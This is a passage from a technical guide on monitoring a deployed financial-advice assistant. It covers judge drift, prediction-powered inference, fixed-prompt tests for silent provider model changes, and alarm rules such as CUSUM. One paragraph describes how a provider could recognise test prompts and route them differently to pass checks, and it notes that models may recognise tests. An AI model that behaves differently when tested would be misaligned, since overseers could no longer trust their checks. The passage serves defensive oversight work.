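change in true rate = change in flag rate / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

A rise from 2.44% to 2.88% then means a rise of 0.44 / 0.88 = 0.5 percentage points in the true rate. An error in the original estimate of specificity barely affects this result, but the calculation depends on the judge staying the same.

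The firm should therefore freeze the judge's model version, instructions, settings and flag threshold, just as it records those of the assistant. Freezing them may not be enough if the firm reaches the judge through a provider, since Facchini found that parts of the serving system can change even when the model name is pinned. Running an open-weight judge on the firm's own machines gives it more control.

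The firm also needs to test whether the judge has changed. It can have the judge rescore a fixed set of human-labelled conversations every week or so. Because the conversations and labels don't change, a lasting change in the flags must come from the judge. If the set includes 2,000 acceptable conversations, a judge with a specificity of 98% will flag about 40 of them. After the slip to 97.56%, it will flag about 49. Several runs at the start will show how much the count varies by chance. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that guidance for practitioners already recommends rerunning the same human-labelled set when the judge changes. When a provider retires the old judge, the firm should score the set with both versions before switching.

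A fixed set contains only old answers, so it can still miss a drop in the judge's accuracy on answers from an updated assistant. Fiedler shows that the same judge's accuracy can differ between the models it scores. The study measured sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guessing. On biology questions, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53 when judging answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.18 when judging answers from Gemma 3 12B. On maths questions, the two figures were 0.67 and 0.64. In one comparison, reusing a single calibration for both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

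*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relied on this assumption when it used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On 164 pairs labelled by people, the model had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The study then used those two figures to correct the results for 65,704 pairs, and it lists the assumption that they stay constant as a limitation. The specificity estimate came from 94 pairs, so the true value could be anywhere from about 91% to 99%. That range is too wide to be useful to a bank measuring a 0.5% rate.

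### Combining many machine scores with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference measures the judge's errors on current traffic instead of assuming that old error rates still apply. The judge scores everything, and people label a small random sample of the same conversations. In the version that Fiedler gives, known as PPI++,

estimated rate = H + λ × (J_all − J_sample),

where H is the rate that people find in the sample, J_all is the judge's flag rate across all traffic, and J_sample is its flag rate in the sample. The number λ controls how much the estimate relies on the judge. If λ is 0, the firm ignores the judge. If it is 1, the estimate is the judge's overall flag rate plus the average error that people found in the sample. PPI++ chooses a value that makes the estimate as precise as possible.

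Suppose human reviewers find that 18% of answers in a random sample of 1,000 leave out something the client needed. The judge flags 20% of that sample (J_sample) but 22% of all 100,000 answers from the same ten days (J_all), so the sample probably contains slightly too few bad answers. With λ at 0.8, the firm raises its estimate from 18% to 18% + 0.8 × (22% − 20%) = 19.6%. If the judge then becomes stricter towards all answers, J_all and J_sample both rise and the estimate stays about right.

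For a true rate of 20% and a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, this method makes 1,000 human labels about as informative as 3,000 would be alone. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use it to trigger alarms in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. They show that the estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is; a poor judge only makes it less precise.

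Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because prediction-powered inference can be biased if the labelled conversations differ from the traffic the firm wants to measure. Their objection is valid, but the Rogan–Gladen correction requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same. In Fiedler's simulations of comparisons between models, PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference, remained reliable as the judge's accuracy on the two models diverged, while the correction with a shared calibration eventually did worse than the raw flag rates. A firm can draw its labelled sample at random from this week's traffic, but it can't make the judge equally accurate on every new version of the assistant, so prediction-powered inference is the safer choice for continuing monitoring. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*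 (2026), most versions of the method assume that earlier results do not influence which items people label, so reviewers should not use those results to choose conversations.

Neither method helps much with forbidden recommendations, because false flags outnumber correct ones by more than four to one. The firm can do better by using the judge's flags to decide which conversations people read. The table shows four ways to use 1,000 human labels over ten days, assuming the judge scores all 100,000 conversations and the true rate is 0.5%.

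| Use of the human labels | Standard error of the estimated rate |
|---|---|
| Label a random sample and ignore the judge | 0.22 percentage points |
| Label a random sample and use PPI++ | 0.20 percentage points |
| Label a random sample, estimate the judge's accuracy and correct its flag rate | 0.51 percentage points |
| Label 500 flagged and 500 unflagged conversations, then weight them | 0.11 percentage points |

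The last option is the weighted sampling described earlier, using the judge to sort conversations. Over ten days, the judge flags about 2,440 conversations, so each flagged conversation that staff read represents about five, and each unflagged one they read represents about 195. Staff would find about 92 forbidden recommendations, instead of the five expected in a random sample. If the judge's specificity falls, the flagged group grows and the weights change, but the estimate remains unbiased.

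This method is still weak at counting the forbidden recommendations that the judge misses, about five a day in the example. The 500 unflagged conversations have only about a 23% chance of including one, so in most ten-day periods the estimate will be slightly too low. When they do include one, it will add about 0.2 percentage points to the estimate. Reading more unflagged conversations would help, as would using a second judge from another model family to look for cases the first one missed.

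## Testing with fixed prompts whether the model itself has changed

Scores from live traffic can show that the assistant's answers have changed, but not whether the model changed or clients asked different questions. In the earlier example, a fall in the markets raised the handover rate without any change in the assistant. The firm can rule out a change in questions by using a fixed prompt, which is a test question sent repeatedly in the same form. If the assistant handed over "Should I sell my bond fund before I retire?" in 90% of runs at approval and does so in 60% now, a change in what clients ask can't explain the drop.

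If the firm sends fixed prompts through the whole assistant, with its instructions, documents and tools, the responses will reflect changes by both the firm and the provider. To test for the provider's changes alone, the firm can send the prompts straight to the provider's interface with nothing added.

The prompt text must be identical each time, down to the last character. If the standing instructions insert today's date, for example, the prompt changes every day. In the year-long comparison of GPT-4.1 described earlier, Facchini saved every prompt when sending it and used a hash to check that the files from the two years matched. In the 2025 round, however, the software didn't save the model name that OpenAI returned, so the only evidence of which model answered is the code that made the requests.

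### What a pinned name covers

A firm that uses a pinned version still needs these tests, because pinning does not cover the software that serves the model. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause when a customer notices unexpected differences under an unchanged model name.

A model's name can also give the wrong impression of whether its version is fixed. Anthropic's newer names, such as claude-opus-5, contain no date but refer to one fixed version, while its older short names, such as claude-sonnet-4-5, point to whichever dated version is most recent.

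OpenAI's *Advanced usage* says that outputs may differ when the fingerprint changes. But the fingerprint also changes when the customer alters the request's parameters, according to OpenAI's guide to reproducible outputs, so the firm should compare fingerprints only between identical requests.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine model providers disclose. All nine offer versioned names, and five document a name that customers can pin to a fixed version. None publishes anything that would let an outsider confirm which model is answering. DeepSeek used one name, deepseek-chat, for ten documented releases in 19 months. The hosting company matters too, because Microsoft's Azure service by default applies content filters that OpenAI's own interface does not.

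A pinned version is also available only for a limited time. Facchini found that OpenAI and Mistral both state a six-month notice period for retiring generally available models, but each gave only three months' notice for the model in the study. None of the contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same.

### Repeating a set of tasks

A task test set is a fixed collection of realistic questions with a score for each answer. The firm already has one if it built its baseline as described earlier. Using it to look for changes takes four steps:

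1. Freeze the questions, instructions, documents and tool results.
2. Run each question about ten times, spread over several days, and score the answers.
3. Repeat the whole round a few weeks later, when nobody knows of any change, to measure how much results vary between rounds.
4. Repeat it on a schedule and compare each question with its own earlier results.

Facchini's results show why the third step matters. GPT-4.1's preference for founders from elite universities fell by 0.10 standard deviations over the year, much more than the change of about 0.01 in the five weeks after the second round. Its preference for female founders moved as much in those five weeks as it had over the year, so ordinary variation could explain both changes.

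Two newer models were less steady over the same five weeks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the preference for elite universities fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had already risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run, so Facchini treats the fall as instability. With Claude Fable 5.1, the preference rose from 0.71 to 0.88 although the model's name hadn't changed, and the difference passed the strictest statistical test. In the later run, the first fifth of the requests took 48 minutes and the other four-fifths took 18, so something about the service had probably changed partway through. This is another reason to spread a round over several days.

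A task test set also needs more than one score. When DeepSeek's older model chose to invest, it gave founders from elite universities about €30,000 more than other founders. Its successor gave them only about €9,000 more, but the gap between the two groups in how often it invested grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. A firm that recorded only the amounts invested would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

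In the earlier example, asking the client assistant 100 questions ten times each gave a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. The difference between two such rounds has a standard error of 1.0 point, so the firm has an 80% chance of detecting a change of 2.8 points in the handover rate on those questions.

The firm can also focus on questions known to cause trouble. Suppose 20 questions each draw a forbidden recommendation in 10% of runs at approval. If the firm runs each question 50 times per round, it has an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 14%. The same proportional rise in live traffic, from 0.5% to 0.7%, would add only two cases to a sample of 1,000 conversations.

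However, task scores are not a very sensitive way to detect a changed model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared models with their quantized versions. Quantization stores a model's weights as less precise numbers, which saves the provider memory and money. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its quantized version 77.8%. The differences on three other tests were mostly small compared with the variation between runs. A firm that looked only at scores would probably miss a provider's switch to a quantized version.

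### Comparing two sets of answers

Checking for identical text doesn't work, because answers vary even at a temperature of zero. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several hosted services and to their own copies of the same models, the outputs never matched exactly. Asking a model to identify itself doesn't help much either, because in their tests the answers usually identified the model's family or developer but not its size or whether it was quantized.

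Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a statistical comparison between two sets of answers. Their method needs no scores and works as follows:

1. Collect a reference set of answers, for example ten answers to each of 25 prompts. For a closed model, this has to be a set that the firm saved earlier.
2. Send the same prompts with the same settings and collect a new set.
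3. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Combine the average counts into a distance between the two sets.
5. Use a permutation test to find out whether chance could explain that distance.

In the fourth step,

distance = (average match within the old set) + (average match within the new set) − 2 × (average match between the sets).

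Suppose the old answers to one prompt are "you could wait" and "you could sell", and the new ones are "you should wait" and "you should sell", with one token per word. The two old answers match in two positions, and so do the two new ones. An old and a new answer match in 1.5 positions on average, so the distance is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1. If the model hadn't changed, an old and a new answer would match in about as many positions as two old or two new answers do, and the distance would be close to zero.

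For the permutation test, the software pools all the answers to each prompt, splits them at random into two groups and computes the distance again, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If only 10 of the 1,000 random splits give a distance at least as large as the original, the p-value is 0.01, and chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The test suits language models because it requires no assumption about how the answers vary.

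Counting matches by position worked better on small samples than the alternatives Gao and colleagues tried, although it is crude. An extra word shifts everything after it, so "Yes, you could wait" doesn't match "you could wait" in any position. With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting quantization or watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that some providers could add to text). It could also detect a model that the researchers had trained further on computer code, even though the test prompts asked for continuations of Wikipedia articles. A firm's prompts therefore don't have to be about the subject that changed.

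In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, each a version of one of Meta's Llama models offered by a particular company. They could use Meta's published weights as a reliable reference. The test flagged 11 of the endpoints, and each audit cost less than $1. One company's version of a small Llama model differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

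Cai and colleagues got much weaker results a year later. The test detected 8-bit quantization of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5%, the rate expected by chance. It did better on larger models, unless the simulated provider used the quantized version for only a fifth of the answers. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Gao and colleagues, who had found the test strong against 8-bit quantization too. The 77.4% may therefore not apply to a firm's own model.

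Newer tests are better at catching substitution, but they check for something somewhat different. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) report in *API-TAIL* an acceptable false alarm rate on all 26 honest endpoints they tested, and they could detect 10% substitution with a few hundred requests. Part of the scoring runs on the tester's own hardware, which presumably requires a copy of the model, and a customer of a closed model doesn't have one. *KBF* (2026) describes a check of whether a reseller is supplying the model it advertises, meant to tolerate differences in system prompts, settings and serving software. That is sensible when accusing a reseller of fraud, but a firm monitoring approved behaviour wants to know about those differences.

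### Tracking log probabilities

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use log probabilities in a test that sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply:

1. Send "x" several times and record the log probabilities of the likeliest next tokens, usually between 5 and 20 of them.
2. Do the same later.
3. Average each token's log probability within each period. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest value in that list.
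4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average those differences:

S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i(before) − a_i(after)|,

where n is the number of different tokens and a_i is the average log probability of token *i*.

5. Run a permutation test on S, shuffling the replies between the two periods.

The averaging is necessary because the same request gives slightly different log probabilities each time. In the earlier example, the probability of "could" falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and that of "should" rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The log probabilities change by 0.18 and 0.22, so S is 0.20. If random variation moves each average by only about 0.02, almost no random shuffle will produce a value that large.

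Further training or quantization usually alters weights throughout a model, which slightly changes its response to almost any prompt. Even a prompt as simple as the letter "x" can therefore reveal a change in how the model answers questions about pensions. Longer prompts were barely better at revealing such changes.

To measure accuracy, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models by training them further, deleting weights or adding random noise. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Log probability tracking scored 0.915, a set of 100 algebra questions 0.878, and model equality testing 0.670. The confidence intervals of the first two overlap, so the main advantage of log probability tracking over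 the algebra questions is its lower cost. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly sampling costs $0.14 with log probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with model equality testing. Log probability tracking could often detect a single step of further training, but it was less reliable at detecting LoRA, a lighter form of training that changes the weights much less.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Most of the endpoints belonged to companies that mainly host such models, which partly explains the imbalance. The finding still matters to a bank that chooses an open-weight model for its stability and then pays another company to run it.

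They found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This is reassuring about large changes but is only weak evidence against small ones, because the live system used a much higher threshold than the benchmark. It reported a change only if S was above 1.0, meaning that token probabilities had moved by a factor of more than about 2.7 on average. It would have missed the move from 0.6 to 0.5 in the example.

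### Prompts on which two tokens nearly tie

Many providers don't return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes B3IT, a method that uses only the model's text output and is about as accurate as methods that use log probabilities. It relies on "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied.

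Low temperature makes such prompts very sensitive to small changes in the model, as the formula given earlier shows. If two tokens have equal raw scores, each has a 50% chance at any temperature above zero. If an update raises one score by 0.1, that token's probability rises to 52.5% at a temperature of 1, which would take thousands of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99.995%. A prompt for which one token scores clearly higher than the rest is useless at that temperature, because the model picks the same token before and after a small change.

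Exact ties should almost never happen in theory. In practice they are common enough to find, because computers round numbers and because the scores vary slightly from one request to the next. The method has two stages:

1. **Setting up.** Send many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature. Keep five that produce more than one answer, and sample each of those 50 times as a reference.
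2. **Checking.** Send each of the five prompts three more times. For each prompt, compute the total variation distance between the new answers and the reference, then average the five distances.

If a prompt used to produce two tokens equally often and now always produces one of them, its distance is 0.5. With only three samples per prompt, an unchanged model has a 25% chance of giving the same token all three times, but about a 0.1% chance of doing so on all five prompts.

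B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 on altered versions of nine open-weight models, at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The next-best text-only method reached 0.61 at a similar cost. Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight persistent changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company began redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model. The study covered only cheap endpoints, so the models that banks mostly use may change at a different rate.

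### What each test needs from the provider

| Test | What the provider must allow | AUC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task test set (100 algebra questions) | Text answers | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Text answers with unchanged settings | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| B3IT | Text answers, low temperature, a visible first token | 0.9 | $2.20 |

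The B3IT figures come from a later benchmark with more models, so small differences between B3IT's AUC and those of the other methods mean little. All the altered models had at most 9 billion parameters, and nobody outside the providers can run the same experiment on the largest closed models.

The two cheapest tests can't be used on many of the models a firm might choose. In the log probability study, only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. Cai and colleagues listed Anthropic among the providers that did not return them in March 2025. B3IT can't run as its designers intended on the newer Claude and Gemini models, because customers can no longer lower the temperature. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 73% to 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. B3IT also failed on two endpoints that hid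 the model's reasoning, because it requires access to the first token the model writes.

Providers can make these tests harder without meaning to. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, but not through OpenAI's own interface. This blocked Chauvin and colleagues' one-token requests. Requesting 16 tokens would still cost less than $2 a year, but the test would be impossible if a provider stopped returning log probabilities.

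A dishonest provider could go further and treat test prompts differently. Nobody sends the letter "x" every hour for any other reason, so the provider could recognise it and return stored log probabilities. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that compares incoming prompts with known test questions, then sends any matches to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one. Every test in the table would then pass. The firm can make this harder by using the same account for tests and live traffic, keeping its questions private and writing them in the style of real clients. A large provider has little reason to risk this, because customers would treat it as fraud if they found out. Models may also recognise tests without any instruction from the provider, which a later section covers.

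The firm should also read the provider's terms before it starts testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, either directly or through clauses about competing products that could plausibly cover it. A bank checking its own assistant isn't building a competing product, but Cohere's terms prohibit benchmarking more generally, so a firm using Cohere should get written permission.

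### Suspected changes without confirmation

On the benchmarks, the researchers knew which models had changed because they had made the changes themselves, but they don't know this for live services. The 37 suspected changes are the points where the test statistic crossed a threshold, and some may be false alarms. The study also can't show how many real changes the test missed.

Chauvin and colleagues asked several providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Nebius's statement is weak support for the method, because a company that often changes its systems will have changed something near almost any date.

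Better evidence is technically possible. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the hosting company Replicate identifies each model version by a hash of its contents, so a customer can check later that it is using the same version. Secure hardware can also produce proof of which model is running. Cai and colleagues found that such hardware reduced total output by less than 3% when handling 64 requests at once. But the provider has to offer the proof, and the customer has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

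Until providers do so, a firm can check its own detector. It can run the test on the model's predecessor for a day, which should raise an alarm. It can also split the results from a quiet week in two and compare the halves, which usually should not raise one. These checks show whether the test detects a large change and how often it raises false alarms, but not how small a change it can detect.

### A changed model may make no difference to clients

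These tests show that something changed, but not whether the change matters to the assistant's users. In one of the 37 cases, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in how the service converts tokens to text. The test can also often detect a single step of further training, which would probably make no visible difference to an answer about account fees.

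Gao and colleagues compared their distance measure with accuracy on a set of programming problems. The distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy. Some pairs produced very different wording but were almost equally accurate, often because both failed nearly every problem in different ways.

The opposite error, missing a change that affects clients, is more dangerous. Suppose the provider adds a safety filter that blocks any answer mentioning retirement savings. The model's weights stay the same and the letter "x" shouldn't trigger the filter, so log probability tracking won't detect the change, even though hundreds of clients a day may be getting refusals. The test could also miss a change that only makes answers shorter, because the first token may stay the same. The firm therefore can't use log probability tracking as its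 only check, however sensitive it is to changes in the weights.

### A schedule for the client assistant

The investment firm can run a cheap test all the time and, less often, a task test set that measures the behaviour the firm approved.

| When | What the firm runs | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour | Log probability tracking or B3IT, sent straight to the provider | Whether the model or the way the provider serves it has changed |
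| Every day, if the provider allows neither | Model equality testing with 25 prompts and ten answers to each | The same, but less reliably |
| Every week | The task test set, 100 questions with ten runs each, through the whole assistant | Whether the assistant still behaves as approved on those questions |
| After a change at the firm, a provider's notice or an alarm from the cheap test | The task test set, plus 50 runs of each of the 20 risky questions | Whether the change affects approved behaviour |
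| Before the provider retires a version | The task test set on the old and new versions in the same week | How the replacement differs |

If the provider allows it, the firm can run the hourly test with reasoning switched off, because the weights are the same and the replies are cheaper. The task test set has to use the reasoning setting the firm approved. Hourly tests at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 438 false alarms a year from an unchanged model, so the firm needs a rule designed for repeated testing, which the next section explains.

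The choice shouldn't depend on cost. The daily alternative would cost about $60 a year at the GPT-4.1 prices used above, though more for a model that reasons before it answers. A weekly round of the task test set produces 1,000 answers. Scoring them with a model judge costs about $40 a week, at the four cents an answer in the earlier example, plus the cost of generating the answers. If the cheap test misses a new filter on retirement questions, the weekly round also limits how long the filter could go unnoticed.

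Suppose the hourly test raises an alarm, and the next day the firm runs the 20 risky questions 50 times each. If forbidden recommendations still appear in about 10% of the answers and the other task scores are within tolerance, the firm can record the change and keep the assistant running. If they now appear in 20%, the firm has, within a day of the alarm, strong evidence of a harmful change. The live sample of 100 conversations a day would provide much weaker evidence. Even if the rate among clients had also doubled, the firm could expect to find only ten forbidden recommendations in ten days, instead of five.

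## Deciding when a difference should raise an alarm

Banks that monitor credit-scoring models usually compare distributions with the population stability index (PSI). The bank sorts borrowers into categories, such as bands of credit score, and compares each category's share today with its share when the bank built the model:

PSI = Σ_j (q_j − p_j) × ln(q_j / p_j),

where p_j is the baseline share of category *j* and q_j is the current share. The index is zero if nothing has moved. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace both the index and its usual cut-offs to Lewis, who published them in 1994. Below 0.1 the bank does nothing, between 0.1 and 0.25 it investigates, and above 0.25 it may have to rebuild the model.

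These cut-offs are too high for the investment firm. For its smallest harmful change, from 88/8/4 to 82/12/6, the three terms are 0.0042, 0.0162 and 0.0081, which give a PSI of about 0.029. Handovers and refusals have both risen by half, but the PSI is less than a third of the first cut-off, 0.1. It reaches that cut-off only when both have doubled from their original levels. By then, 1,600 clients a day would be waiting for advisers who can deal with 1,200. Forbidden recommendations could triple from 0.5% to 1.5% and produce a PSI of only 0.011.

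The cut-offs also do not adjust for sample size. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a population with ten equal categories and found that, with 50 borrowers, the PSI reached 0.25 about 24% of the time even though nothing had changed. With 500 borrowers and a real shift worth 0.1, it reached 0.25 only 0.03% of the time. The first result is more damaging, because a shift worth 0.1 sits on the line between "do nothing" and "investigate" and so should not call for a new model even in a large sample.

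In large samples, the PSI multiplied by the number of observations follows a chi-square distribution when nothing has changed. For the assistant's three outcomes and 1,000 conversations, the PSI would then exceed 0.006 only 5% of the time, so a value of 0.029 is overwhelming evidence of a change. With 100 conversations a day, the PSI of an unchanged assistant would exceed 0.029 on roughly one day in four.

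Potgieter and colleagues propose a replacement, Σ_j (q_j − p_j)² / p_j, with a cut-off that depends on the sample size, the number of categories and the largest shift the bank will tolerate in any category. This is much closer to the tolerance the firm set for its baseline. However, the tolerated shift can't be larger than the smallest baseline share. If the firm made forbidden recommendations a category of their own, with a baseline share of 0.5%, it could tolerate a shift of no more than half a percentage point in any category, so it should monitor forbidden recommendations separately.

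### Why repeated checks mislead

A test at the usual 5% significance level raises a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. If the firm tracks 20 independent measures and tests each one every day, it will get one false alarm a day on average, and at least one on 64% of days. Measures that move together produce false alarms in clusters, but the average is still one a day. Staff who get false alarms this often will soon stop reading the alarms.

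The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. It works no matter how the measures are related. With 20 daily tests at 0.25% each, the firm would get a false alarm every 20 days on average. To get only one a year, it would have to test each measure at about 0.014%, and would then need more data to detect a real change.

Another approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. This suits a laboratory that screens thousands of genes once, but it is awkward for a monitor that runs for years. As *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) points out, if the firm stops monitoring after a false alarm but before any real change, every change it has reported is false.

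Repeatedly testing a growing set of data can also cause false alarms, even when a firm tracks only one measure. Suppose the firm tests the handover rate after 100 conversations, again after 200, and so on, stopping the first time chance variation moves the rate far enough to trigger an alarm. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance that at least one test raises a false alarm grows as the firm runs more tests.

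*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms. It simulated streams of 1,200 items from two public datasets with human ratings. At every fifth item, a model judge rescored an answer that people had already rated, and several tests checked for changes in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings. One test compared the recent average gap with its baseline at the 5% level after every new score, which Li describes as the usual practice in industry. When nothing had changed, this test raised a false alarm in 75% of streams from one dataset and 67% from the other. In streams where the judge did change, 16 of 60 alarms on the first dataset came before the change.

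The hourly test of the provider's model has the same weakness. To get only one false alarm a year, the firm would need to use a significance level of about 0.011%. A permutation test with 1,000 random shuffles can't produce a p-value that low, so the firm would need at least 10,000. It could instead wait for three consecutive hourly alarms, which would happen by chance about once a year if the tests were independent. They aren't quite independent if the firm compares every hour with the same reference sample, because an unusual sample skews all the tests in the same direction. Results from a few quiet weeks will show how often the rule actually gives a false alarm.

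### How many conversations a test needs

Before choosing an alarm rule, the firm should work out whether it collects enough data to detect the change it cares about. NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives a formula for comparing a measured rate with a fixed baseline:

N = [ ( z_a √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_b √(p₁(1 − p₁)) ) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²,

where p₀ is the baseline rate and p₁ is the rate the firm wants to detect. The number z_a is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z_b is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection.

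For forbidden recommendations rising from 0.5% to 1%, the numerator is 1.96 × 0.0705 + 0.84 × 0.0995, or about 0.222. Dividing by 0.005 and squaring gives about 1,970 conversations, assuming perfect labels. If the firm relies on flags from the imperfect judge described earlier, it must detect a rise in the flag rate from 2.44% to 2.88%. That takes about 10,100 conversations, because the gap is smaller and the baseline flag rate is noisier.

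| Change in forbidden recommendations | Perfect labels | Days at 100 a day | Judge's flags | Days at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 0.75% | 7,100 | 71 | 39,600 | 396 |
| 0.5% to 1% | 1,970 | 20 | 10,100 | 101 |
| 0.5% to 1.5% | 580 | 6 | 2,650 | 27 |

If the rate doubles, 50 more clients a day receive a forbidden recommendation. That adds up to about 1,000 more clients in 20 days and about 5,000 more in 101 days. The firm can shorten the 101-day wait to about one day by having the judge score all 10,000 daily conversations, but people would still have to check that the judge itself hadn't changed.

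The formula slightly underestimates the sample needed for rare events. NIST gives a correction that adds 1/(p₁ − p₀) to the total, or 200 conversations here. The formula also assumes that the old rate is known exactly. If the firm has to estimate that rate from a sample too, it needs about 4,700 conversations from each period. The firm has little reason to want an alarm when forbidden recommendations fall, so it can test only for a rise, which reduces the 1,970 to about 1,600.

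These numbers apply only to a single test at the end of the period. A firm that plans for 1,970 conversations but tests the results every day is back to repeated checking.

### CUSUM

Factories faced this problem long before banks did, and *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) describes the early solutions. Shewhart's control chart raises an alarm when the latest measurement falls outside fixed limits. It is easy to run but slow to detect small changes, because it ignores earlier measurements. Page's CUSUM (cumulative sum) method instead adds up small pieces of evidence over time.

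The firm specifies two distributions: f₀ for approved behaviour and f₁ for the change it wants to catch. After each observation X_n, it updates a running total,

W_n = max( 0, W_{n−1} + ln[ f₁(X_n) / f₀(X_n) ] ),

and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold *b*.

Suppose the firm wants to catch a rise in handovers from 8% to 12%. A handover is 1.5 times as likely under the higher rate, so it adds ln(0.12/0.08) = 0.405 to the total. Any other conversation is slightly less likely under the higher rate, so it adds ln(0.88/0.92) = −0.044. Ten conversations with three handovers raise the total by about 0.9, and ten with none lower it by 0.44, though never below zero. This floor prevents a long period with few handovers from hiding a later rise.

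At the approved rate, the total tends to fall and keeps returning to zero. At 12%, it rises by an average of about 0.0095 per conversation. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which measures how much evidence one observation provides.

A threshold of *b* guarantees that the average run length, which is the average number of observations before a false alarm, is at least e^b. If the firm scores 100 conversations a day and wants at most one false alarm a year, it can set *b* to ln(36,500), or 10.5. The guarantee is very cautious, though, and with this threshold the firm would take about ten days to detect the rise to 12%. Halme and Koivunen note that a firm can find a more exact threshold by simulation. The following table gives approximate values for the handover example.

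| Average time between false alarms | Threshold | Average detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 3.2 | 2.5 days |
| One year | 5.6 | 5 days |
| Ten years | 7.9 | 7.5 days |

Reducing false alarms from one a year to one every ten years adds only two and a half days to the detection delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the run length, divided by the divergence. No method can do fundamentally better when false alarms are rare, and CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of any method with the same run length, provided that the firm has specified both distributions correctly and the observations are independent. If forbidden recommendations double from 0.5% to 1%, the same calculation gives a delay of about 16 days at one false alarm a year.

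The right balance between false alarms and delay depends on how much harm each does. A false alarm from the hourly test of the provider's model leads only to one extra run of the task test set, so the firm can accept one a month. An alarm that makes the firm suspend the assistant sends thousands of clients to its advisers, so even one false alarm a year may be too many. Halme and Koivunen also describe a version of CUSUM for cases in which each further day of delay does more harm than the last, as when losses compound. This version adds a constant to the total at every step, which makes the alarm come sooner.

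CUSUM is sensitive to errors in its two distributions. If handovers rise to only 9.5%, the total still tends to fall, because with f₀ at 8% and f₁ at 12%, it rises on average only when the rate is above 9.9%. The firm should therefore base f₁ on the smallest harmful change rather than the change it expects. An error in the baseline is worse. If the true approved rate was 9% and the firm recorded 8%, a monitor set for one false alarm a year would raise one roughly every two months. A baseline measured on 1,000 conversations has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so a one-point error is quite likely.

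### Testing by betting

Testing by betting uses the same ingredients to give a different guarantee. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the bets are fair and the gambler can't expect to profit. If the gambler makes a large profit anyway, the claim is probably false.

For the handover example, the firm multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.12/0.08 = 1.5 after a handover and by 0.88/0.92 = 0.957 after any other conversation. At the approved rate of 8%, the average multiplier is

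0.08 × 1.5 + 0.92 × 0.957 = 1,

so the bet is fair. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 times its starting value to 1 in 20. The firm raises an alarm at £20 and has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however often it looks and however long it continues.

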